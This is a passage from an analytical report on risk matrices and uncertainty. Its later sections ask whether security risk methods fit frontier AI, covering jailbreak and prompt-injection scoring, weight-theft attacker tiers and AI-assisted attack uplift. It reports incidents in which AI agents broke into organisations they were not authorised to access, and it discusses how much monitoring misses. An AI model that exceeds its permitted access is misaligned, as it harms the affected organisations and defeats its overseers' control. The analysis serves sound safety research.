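Suppose two sites are both rated "high" risk. The expected loss at one could be ten times that at the other, because each category covers a wide range of values. One rating could be based on much weaker evidence. The assessors at one site may have agreed immediately, while those at the other argued at length and then deferred to the most senior person.

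A single category can cover a very wide range. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) describes a scale from the oil industry on which any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP's Macondo blowout cost, also scores 6.

Assessors often disagree because of how a scale is worded. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of cars. Assessors rate how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. One category is "a few times a year" and the next is "once a month or more often", so a situation that comes up six times a year could go in either. The choice matters because moving a borderline case down from the strictest safety class can halve the cost of development. CVSS users similarly disagreed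 over what counts as another person's action.

Finer categories would reduce the spread within each one, but they wouldn't improve the evidence, and they would give assessors more boundaries to disagree about.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Most of the methods in the table end in a risk matrix or can feed one. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables. His main objections are easy to see on a very small one. Let likelihood and consequence both run from 0 to 1, and split each scale at 0.5:

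| | Consequence below 0.5 | Consequence 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Likelihood below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a consequence of 0.49 is low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a consequence of 0.10 is medium. But multiplying the two numbers gives

$$0.49 \times 0.49 = 0.24, \qquad 0.51 \times 0.10 = 0.05,$$

so the "low" risk has nearly five times the expected loss of the "medium" one. Someone might reply that expected loss isn't everything, as Kaplan and Garrick argued. That doesn't help here, since the two risks are about equally likely and the "low" one does five times the harm.

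The blog post *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains Cox's conditions for a sensible matrix. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, risks of equal size should get the same colour as far as possible, and a small change should never move a risk straight from bottom to top. Our matrix meets only the first condition. If both numbers in the first example rise from 0.49 to 0.51, the rating jumps from low to high.

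Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Our table can do this for one pair in eight if the risks are spread evenly over it, because only pairs of one high and one low risk are certain to be ranked correctly. We calculate that when it ranks a medium risk above a low one, the order is wrong about 17% of the time.

The results get much worse if likely events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose likelihood and consequence always add to 0.75. Every "low" risk then has an expected loss between 0.125 and 0.141, and every "medium" risk has one below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a low and a medium risk in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, and Eight to Late (2009) notes that such cases are quite common.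 Security is probably one such case, because vandals are more numerous than hostile states and do less damage. But if likelihood and consequence rise together, the matrix ranks risks quite well.

Real standards can produce these reversals too. Krisper retells an example from Cox about a US military standard for system safety. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent". Each small leak is negligible, so the first machine's risk is rated medium. Each large leak is marginal or critical, so the second machine's risk is rated high. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

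### Rankings that depend on the scale

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 30 that recommended risk matrices and showed one in use. In most of these papers, some red cells in the matrix represented smaller risks than some yellow cells.

They also found that 25 of the papers gave higher scores to worse risks and five gave lower scores to worse risks. This sounds like a harmless difference in convention, but it can change the ranking. Suppose assessors score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply:

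| | Likelihood | Consequence | Product if 5 is worst | Same risk scored with 1 as worst | Product if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 and 5 | 5 |
| Risk B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 and 4 | 12 |

If 5 is the worst score on the scale, B ranks as the worse risk because its 6 is higher than A's 5. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is the worst score, A ranks as worse because its 5 is now closer to the bad end than B's 12. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which "severe losses" ranked ahead of blowout prevention until he reversed the scale.

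The problem, as with the warehouse and the chemical plant, is multiplying ranks. Krisper objects to any arithmetic on ranks because they give only an order, but we would make an exception for adding scores when each step up a scale multiplies the quantity by the same amount, say ten. The sums then rank risks roughly by expected loss, and the direction of the scale doesn't matter. Many matrices have scales like this, but their users often multiply the scores anyway.

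The ranking of risks can also depend on where the designers draw the category boundaries. Thomas and his co-authors stretched the categories by varying amounts and found that the order of the risks changed under most scoring schemes. The order also changes in our small matrix. If we split both scales at 0.48 instead of 0.5, the risk at 0.49 and 0.49 goes from low to high and overtakes the risk that was ranked above it. JPT notes that there is no scientific method for choosing the boundaries, so many companies use the ones in their own best-practice documents.

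### Why people keep using matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends risk matrices as a tool for workshops. He says they promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and help the group reach timely results. He accepts that they can mislead when their users are inexperienced or have an agenda.

This seems right to us for coarse decisions. A team with forty risks to review in one afternoon may only need to separate the few that someone should look at tomorrow from those that can wait. A matrix that meets the first of Cox's conditions can do that, since no risk in its top category is smaller than any risk in its bottom one. It doesn't show which medium risk the team should spend money on, although people regularly use matrices for that.

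Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions, and they think the burden of proof lies with those who recommend them. Cox had noticed the same lack of research, but instead of telling people to give matrices up, he asked them to explain the judgements embedded in each rating. Krisper would replace matrices with ranges and simulation. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, suggests spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more on checking that the critical safeguards work. That is good advice for a site that already knows what it has to protect, but it doesn't help anyone choose between sites.

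### One theft, three decisions

The main ways to show the uncertainty behind a single score are to give a range instead, test which inputs affect the score, or rate the evidence for it. An invented example shows what these methods can change.

A museum owns gold coins worth €10 million. Stronger display cases would cost €60,000 a year and, we assume, stop any theft. The museum's assessors look at records from similar museums and put the chance of losing the coins at 0.5% a year. On the museum's risk matrix, this chance counts as "unlikely" and the risk as medium, which means it can wait. The expected loss also supports waiting, because 0.5% of €10 million is €50,000 a year, less than the cases cost.

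Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see whether the decision changes. The cases would pay for themselves if the coins were worth €12 million, which a valuer can rule out, or if the chance of theft were 0.6%, which nobody can. So the assessors go back to the likelihood. They now say that it could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 3%, because the price of gold has risen sharply since most of the thefts in the records. Using the formula from SaferAI's simulation, the average is

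$$\frac{0.1 + 4 \times 0.5 + 3}{6} = 0.85\% \text{ a year.}$$

The expected loss is now €85,000, so the museum should buy the cases. The best guess is still 0.5%, but the decision changed because the true figure could be further above that guess than below it.

The other remedy is to rate the strength of knowledge behind a judgement, meaning how well its data, assumptions and models are supported. Roger Flage and Terje Aven rate it by whether the data are relevant and reliable, the assumptions are reasonable, experts agree, and anyone understands how the event comes about. *Moving beyond probabilities* (Askeland, Flage and Aven, 2017) develops criteria specifically for security, where many experts avoid probabilities. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) applies the same idea to risk matrices.

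By these criteria the museum's knowledge is weak. The records predate the rise in the gold price, and nobody has asked the police whether a gang is operating in the area. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, a talk on food safety, Aven (2019) said that food is safe if the judged probability of harm is small enough and the supporting knowledge is strong enough. The museum's original estimate might be small enough, but the knowledge supporting it is too weak.

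The weak rating prompts the assessors to ask what they are missing. They decide that there is a 30% chance that a gang is interested, in which case the chance of theft is 2.6% a year, and otherwise it is 0.1%. The average is still 0.85%. But now the museum has another option:

| Decision | Expected cost in the coming year |
|---|---|
| Keep the old cases | €85,000 |
| Buy the new cases | €60,000 |
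| Ask the police, and buy only if a gang is interested | €25,000, plus the cost of asking |

If the police can give a reliable answer, asking first is worth up to €35,000. If the 0.85% had come from good, recent records, the museum would have had nothing useful to ask and should have bought the cases at once. The same probability therefore leads to different decisions depending on the evidence behind it.

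A rating of "weak" is itself an ordinal score, and assessors can disagree about it as they can about any other. The rating was useful to the museum because it made somebody write down what was missing.

### From a worst case to a family of curves

In 1996 Paté-Cornell arranged the ways of treating uncertainty into six levels, from simply naming a danger to a full probabilistic analysis. The museum could stop at any of them:

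| Level | What the museum works out | Decision it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Identify the danger | Thieves could take the coins | None yet |
| 1. Worst case | A loss of €10 million | Buy the cases |
| 2. Plausible upper bound | 3% a year, or €300,000 | Buy the cases |
| 3. Best estimate | 0.5% a year, or €50,000 | Keep the old cases |
| 4. One risk curve | 0.85% a year, with the uncertainty averaged in | Buy the cases |
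| 5. A family of risk curves | 2.6% a year if a gang is interested, 0.1% if not | Ask the police |

The risk curves are of the kind Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but each is a single step here because we assumed that thieves take everything or nothing. At the highest level, the analyst draws a separate curve for each possible state of affairs she can't rule out and gives the probability of each state.

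Higher levels take more work and often aren't needed. If the cases cost €5,000 a year, the best estimate would be enough to justify them, and so would every other level that gives a yearly figure. A worst case is enough to identify a danger worth studying, but the museum can't use it to decide how much to spend, and there is usually a worse case that nobody has thought of. An analyst who multiplies the upper bounds for every factor can get a result far higher than anything she believes.

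### Whether a probability hides more than a label

The risk researcher Aven argued that using only probabilities leaves aspects of uncertainty "hidden", such as a poor understanding of the underlying phenomena. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) questioned whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die to show what a single probability can hide. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance, and it doesn't show if you estimate the chance as 1/3 from the sides you have seen.

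Lohn applies this to a survey in which one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and another group put it at 0.25. Let $C$ be a person's certainty that the catastrophe will happen and $N$ the certainty that it won't, with the rest being ignorance. Lohn treats the stated probability as

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}.$$

Both groups could then have $C = 0.0005$, with $N = 0.4995$ for the sceptics and $N = 0.0015$ for the worried group. On this reading, the two groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't. We don't know if this is what they meant, because nobody asked them.

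Lohn acknowledges that the method has difficulties. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they are instead certain that the alternative is safety, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn's practical advice is more modest, that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

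We think the critics are right that a bare probability doesn't show how well supported it is. The museum's 0.85% looks the same whether it comes from good records or from a guess about a gang. But "medium" hides this too, along with the number itself. Words also make disagreement easier to miss. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that intelligence analysts have read "serious possibility" as anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, so two analysts who sign a report containing that phrase may not realise that they disagree.

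Readers can take numbers to be more exact than they are, as with the DHS scores reported to two decimal places. A range or a note on the evidence can correct for that, but readers have no similar way to recover a probability from a rating of "medium".

### How people respond to matrices, words and numbers

Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. Participants saw invented flood risks either on a matrix or in a short text, and answered questions such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.6 of the 18 harder questions right and those who read the text got 7.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

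Changing the labels helped much more. The researchers told all participants that each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase. In the second experiment, people who saw the steps labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4 answers right on average, compared with 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. Relabelling is an easy improvement for any matrix with scales like these, although more participants said they preferred the ordinary labels.

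Although the format affected how well people understood the risks, it made no detectable difference to their choices in either experiment. Participants chose whether a city should spend its money on making a flood less likely or less harmful, and in the first experiment they chose to reduce the harm about 55% of the time. They were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, so security managers using a matrix with many risks might respond differently. The text versions in the second experiment also included numbers, so the study doesn't compare words alone with numbers.

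*A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* found one study that compared describing a drug's side effects in words alone with adding numbers. People who read only the words thought the risks were much higher and were less willing to join the trial. A security manager who reads "low" could just as easily underestimate the risk.

Risk analysts seem to want a risk description to include more than a probability. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked analysts to compare ways of describing a risk. The analysts found descriptions that included judgements about uncertainty and the strength of knowledge most appropriate. Aven has promoted such descriptions for years, and the study asked for opinions without testing whether the descriptions lead to better decisions.

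## Whether the security methods carry over to frontier AI

Reporting a range or noting that the evidence is weak doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. The older security methods were designed for pacemakers, cars and power plants. How much frontier AI differs from these depends on its role in the harm. It can be the target of an attack, as when someone steals a model. It can be an attacker's tool, as when a gang uses a model to write malicious software. It can also be the source of the harm, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) breaks into a computer that nobody authorised it to access.

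The methods rely on four assumptions, which hold to different degrees in the three cases:

| Assumption | AI as target | AI as tool | AI as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a clear boundary | Yes for stored model files, less so for an agent that reads the web | No, because anyone could be the victim | Only while the agent stays within its limits |
| Assessors can find the weaknesses | Partly, because many lie in how the model responds and not in its code | Partly, in the victims' software | Partly, because a model may behave differently outside tests |
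| The effort an attack needs changes slowly | Not if attackers use AI | No | No, because each new model can do more |
| The adversary is an outsider | Mostly | Yes | No |

Ziosi and colleagues note that risk planning normally starts by defining a system's purpose, users and boundaries. That is difficult for a model that people can use for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues add that classical probabilistic analysis assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system could fail. They think this assumption fits language models poorly, partly because a model's wrong answers can look like right ones.

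### Two meanings of "threat modelling"

In cybersecurity, threat modelling usually means studying a system to protect it, as the infusion pump's designers did when they listed the ways an attacker could get in. Frontier AI developers often use the term differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes it as working out how attackers could use a model to harm others, and which steps of an attack the model would make easier.

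A developer using the first meaning would ask how someone could steal its chatbot or slip instructions into it, while a developer using the second would ask how the chatbot could help someone attack a hospital. A good result on one question doesn't imply a good result on the other, because a model that nobody can steal may still help anyone with an account attack a hospital.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, called these "effect on model" and "effect on world", and recommended building catalogues of attackers' techniques for both. They pointed out that such catalogues cover only hostile people. An AI agent that does harm by itself falls outside both meanings, unless the assessors treat it as the attacker.

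### Scores for attacks on language models

Some attacks on language models use plain language instead of exploiting a coding error. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tried four scoring systems, including CVSS and SSVC, on 56 published attacks, eight of each of seven types, ranging from jailbreaks to tampering with training data. Three language models scored every attack, and the researchers averaged the scores and checked the reasoning.

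Many of the answers hardly varied between attacks. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks were rated "network" for the attacker's required location. In SSVC, 53 were rated as having published attack code. Attack complexity was the only CVSS question that separated the attacks reasonably well. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

This early result supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers drew. If nearly every attacker can reach a chatbot over the internet, "network" is the right answer 55 times. The overall CVSS scores also varied more than their conclusion suggests, with attacks that tamper with a model or its training ranging from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). The researchers measured how much the scores varied but did not compare them with records of which attacks people later used. They also had the language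 models score nine older software flaws, and most answers matched the official ones. But the official scores had been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

A more serious problem is that CVSS measures only harm to systems and their data. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a poison, the service keeps running, no private data leaks, and the person in danger may never have used the model.

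Most of the later work adapts existing scores instead of replacing them. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS and with a risk rating from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The two sometimes gave different severity levels, and OWASP's was usually higher. Most kinds of jailbreak got identical answers.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) proposes a way to score threats that match no recorded flaw. Assessors find an ordinary software flaw that needs similar access and adapt its CVSS answers to the threat. They then assess how exploitable the whole chain of attack steps is, and add impact only for the goal the attacker reaches. This separates the difficulty of an attack from its harm, but the result depends on how well the chosen flaw compares to the threat.

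*SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. Malicious skills that exposed data had an average CVSS score of only 1.84 out of 10, although a language model used as a judge flagged them as suspicious. The flags may well be right, because a score for the skill alone can miss what happens when an agent follows its instructions, but they aren't records of actual harm.

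### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP is developing a separate score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Assessors give each of ten features a 0, 0.5 or 1. The features include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, long-term memory and the ability to change its own code. The formula is

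$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times M\right] \times R,$$

where $B$ is the CVSS score, $F$ the sum of the ten features, $M$ a multiplier for how far exploitation has got, and $R$ a reduction for countermeasures, between 0.67 and 1.

Suppose an agent that manages a company's email has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. Its features add up to 7, someone has published a working attack ($M = 0.97$), and the company has no countermeasures ($R = 1$). Then

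$$6.0 + 4.0 \times 0.7 \times 0.97 = 8.7.$$

In a simpler agent whose feature scores add up to 2, the same flaw would score 6.8. The difference makes sense because the flaw can do more damage in an agent with more freedom and better tools.

The formula works less well for comparing flaws within one agent. In the email agent, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 rises to 7.4 and one with 9.0 rises to 9.7, so the gap between them shrinks from 7 points to 2.3. Even a quirk with a CVSS score of 0 would get 6.8. A security team choosing what to fix first in that agent would do better with the original CVSS scores, despite their faults.

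An earlier version could lower a score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the score for the agent's features, to a system that lets agents make payments. It rated eight of 48 threats as high, and one threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 received an overall score of 6.3. Under version 0.8, a score of 8.9 can't fall unless the company has countermeasures.

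OWASP warns that the scores are not evenly spaced, so users should not average them across findings and should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent. The warning is sensible, but the formula itself adds and multiplies input scores that are not evenly spaced either.

The multiplier $M$ is 1 if attackers are already using a flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists, and 0.5 if neither is true. OWASP treats the first two almost alike on the grounds that people can easily copy an attack written in plain language, and AI can help them adapt it. Researchers could test this against attack records. In Allodi and Massacci's data on ordinary software, the existence of a working attack was a poor indicator that attackers were using the flaw.

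Some incident records now exist, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) used such records for its latest list of the top ten risks to applications built on language models. According to Cyber Security News, the project team collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639, but gave practitioners' votes roughly 75% of the weight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first although it accounts for few recorded incidents. Practitioners' views and the records agreed much better on leaks of sensitive information. Prompt injection may rarely do harm, or victims may rarely notice it, and we can't tell which from the number of incidents alone.

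### Attacker tiers for protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation, sorted possible thieves into five tiers in *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| Tier | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
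| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

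RAND matches the attacker tiers with five levels of security. A developer at level 3, for example, should be able to stop most attackers in tier 3. The tiers serve the same purpose as a nuclear site's design basis threat, so the risk they help to estimate is conditional on an attack.

This method carries over well because stored weights are much like the things security engineers already protect. They are on known computers, most of the people who want them are outsiders, and the developer can hire a team to try to steal them.

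But RAND defined the tiers by human labour. If AI does the work of forty more specialists for a gang of ten, the gang may operate more like a tier 4 group, and a developer that prepared for tier 3 would be less safe than its security level suggests. The developer's own AI agents are also insiders if they have access to the computers that hold the weights, even if no one has bribed or threatened them.

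### Measuring how much AI lowers the cost of an attack

Attackers who use AI may need less effort to carry out an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to measure this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They compare their method to measuring inflation, but instead of the price of a basket of goods, they want to track the effort needed to carry out a basket of typical cyber attacks.

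They first studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They then used records of past break-ins and experts' estimates to find bottlenecks, the steps that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. The third stage is to test an AI model on those steps. The tests can show how fast the model is compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and whether it can repeat the step against many targets. The last stage combines the results into a score for how much the model reduces the time, effort or knowledge an attack takes.

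Speeding up the bottleneck in an attack can save more time than eliminating all the other work. Suppose an attack takes 25 days, with 20 spent finding and exploiting a flaw and five on everything else. An AI system that halves the 20 days saves ten days, twice as much as one that does everything else instantly.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, with up to 30 commands allowed for each. It succeeded in 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection, but in only 6.25% of those that involved exploiting flaws. The researchers judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities. These results are for an early 2025 model and don't show what current models can do.

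The main results are success rates, with a heat map of where costs might fall. A defender still has to guess how much time or money a 40% success rate saves an attacker.

Measuring the effort an attack takes could still make developers' capability thresholds clearer. The Frontier Model Forum says that most of the leading companies' cyber thresholds are about helping people with little expertise, and that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" don't specify how much help. A company could instead set the threshold at, say, halving the time an attack takes. But it would have to choose which attackers to test. The Forum notes that the thresholds generally leave out highly skilled groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

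### Rescoring the attack on a car

The attack on a car's gateway scored 18 points, or medium feasibility, for an expert who needed up to a month. Suppose an AI system lets a merely proficient attacker do the same work in a week. Elapsed time falls from 4 points to 1, and expertise from 6 to 3. She still needs the supplier's restricted documents (3), access to a car (1) and specialised equipment (4), so the total is

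$$1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 12.$$

Feasibility rises to high, and the risk value goes from 3 to 4. Saving only time or only expertise would have left the total at 15, which is still medium feasibility.

Better AI could reduce the first two factors to zero, but the total would stay at 8 unless it also helped her get the documents or do without the equipment. The other factors give less protection against remote attacks. The 2015 Jeep attack scored 25 points for time and expertise alone. If AI had cut the work to under a month, those two factors would have totalled 12 and, with no points for the other factors, the attack's feasibility would have gone from very low straight to high.

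The reduction to a week is an assumption. A manufacturer could test it by giving one group of proficient testers an AI system and another group only the usual tools, then comparing how long each group takes to get past the gateway's software check.

The answer might not stay valid for long, because AI systems are improving quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time in METR's tests. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. On the institute's own cyber tasks, results in 2026 were above the trend since 2024.

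If that rate continued, AI systems would go from reliably doing one day's work to reliably doing about a month's work (20 working days) in 18 months. A car's designers could assume that an attack needs an expert for a month, and an AI system might be able to do that work before the car went on sale. The trend may slow, and a task on a test computer is easier than an attack on a physical car with defenders watching. But a manufacturer should at least record which points were based on people working without AI, and rescore them when much stronger models appear. Smart-card evaluators already do something similar when they stop awarding points for developing an attack that has become familiar.

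### AI agents as the source of harm

If an AI agent does harm by itself, there may be no outside attacker whose motive or skill an assessor can rate. Jackson and colleagues point out that the main methods for quantifying cyber risk don't account for AI systems that act as attackers. They describe how Wisakanto and co-authors adapted probabilistic risk assessment to start from the AI system. Assessors examine the system's abilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They then give a range of risk levels and write down their assumptions. The method covers harm from the system's incompetence as well as from its skill.

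The nuclear engineers' approach carries over too. A developer can assume that an agent will try to exceed its limits, then measure how often the controls stop it, provided the agent doesn't recognise the exercise as a test.

Several incidents in 2026 add to the record of real events. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) mentions a fourth case at Anthropic.

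Unauthorised break-ins by agents are no longer purely hypothetical, but these cases don't give an assessor a rate. The Hugging Face attack could count as one event or as 700, and the agents were in contact with each other, so their actions were not independent. The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed together also share a cause, the misconfigured tests. The July cases all happened while companies were testing their models' hacking skills, which is not what most agents usually do. Some of the events became public only months later, so there may be others that nobody has reported.

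### From a test result to a base rate

Tests at least provide a known number of runs. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions (about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%). That interval accounts only for chance variation among runs under the same conditions, so the rate could fall outside it with other tasks, tools, instructions or safeguards. Another 10,000 runs of the same test would narrow the interval a great deal but wouldn't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

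The institute's other results also depend on the test conditions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used Astra without the cyber safeguards that the public version has.

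Suppose that 1% of a company's agent runs resemble the test with the 8% result, and that unsanctioned actions occur in one in 100,000 of its other runs. Across the company, they would then occur in about one run in 1,200. If only one run in 10,000 resembled the test, they would occur in about one run in 55,000. The company therefore needs to know what share of its runs resemble the test before it can use the 8% to estimate its overall rate.

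Calculating a base rate would therefore require exposure data, like the water company's 1,000 pump-years. A company would have to count its AI agents' runs or hours, broken down by model, type of task, the tools and networks the agents can reach, and whether a person approves important actions. It would also need a fixed definition of an unsanctioned action that separates a minor breach of instructions from a break-in.

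The company also needs to know how much its monitoring misses. Suppose it monitors 10% of 10 million runs and finds 25 unsanctioned actions. If the monitoring catches half of the examples planted to test it, the best estimate is 50 unsanctioned actions in the monitored runs and 500 in total, or one per 20,000 runs. This assumes that the company chose the monitored runs at random.

Anthropic's figure of under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 is a start, but it can't be compared with the institute's 8%, because Anthropic counted certain kinds of rule-breaking per monitored output and the institute counted unsanctioned actions per run. The companies hold most of the data needed for a comparable rate, so outsiders can't calculate one unless the companies share it. Each new model would then need its own count, with the previous model's rate as a starting point, much as an engineer uses the history of similar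 turbines when assessing a new one.
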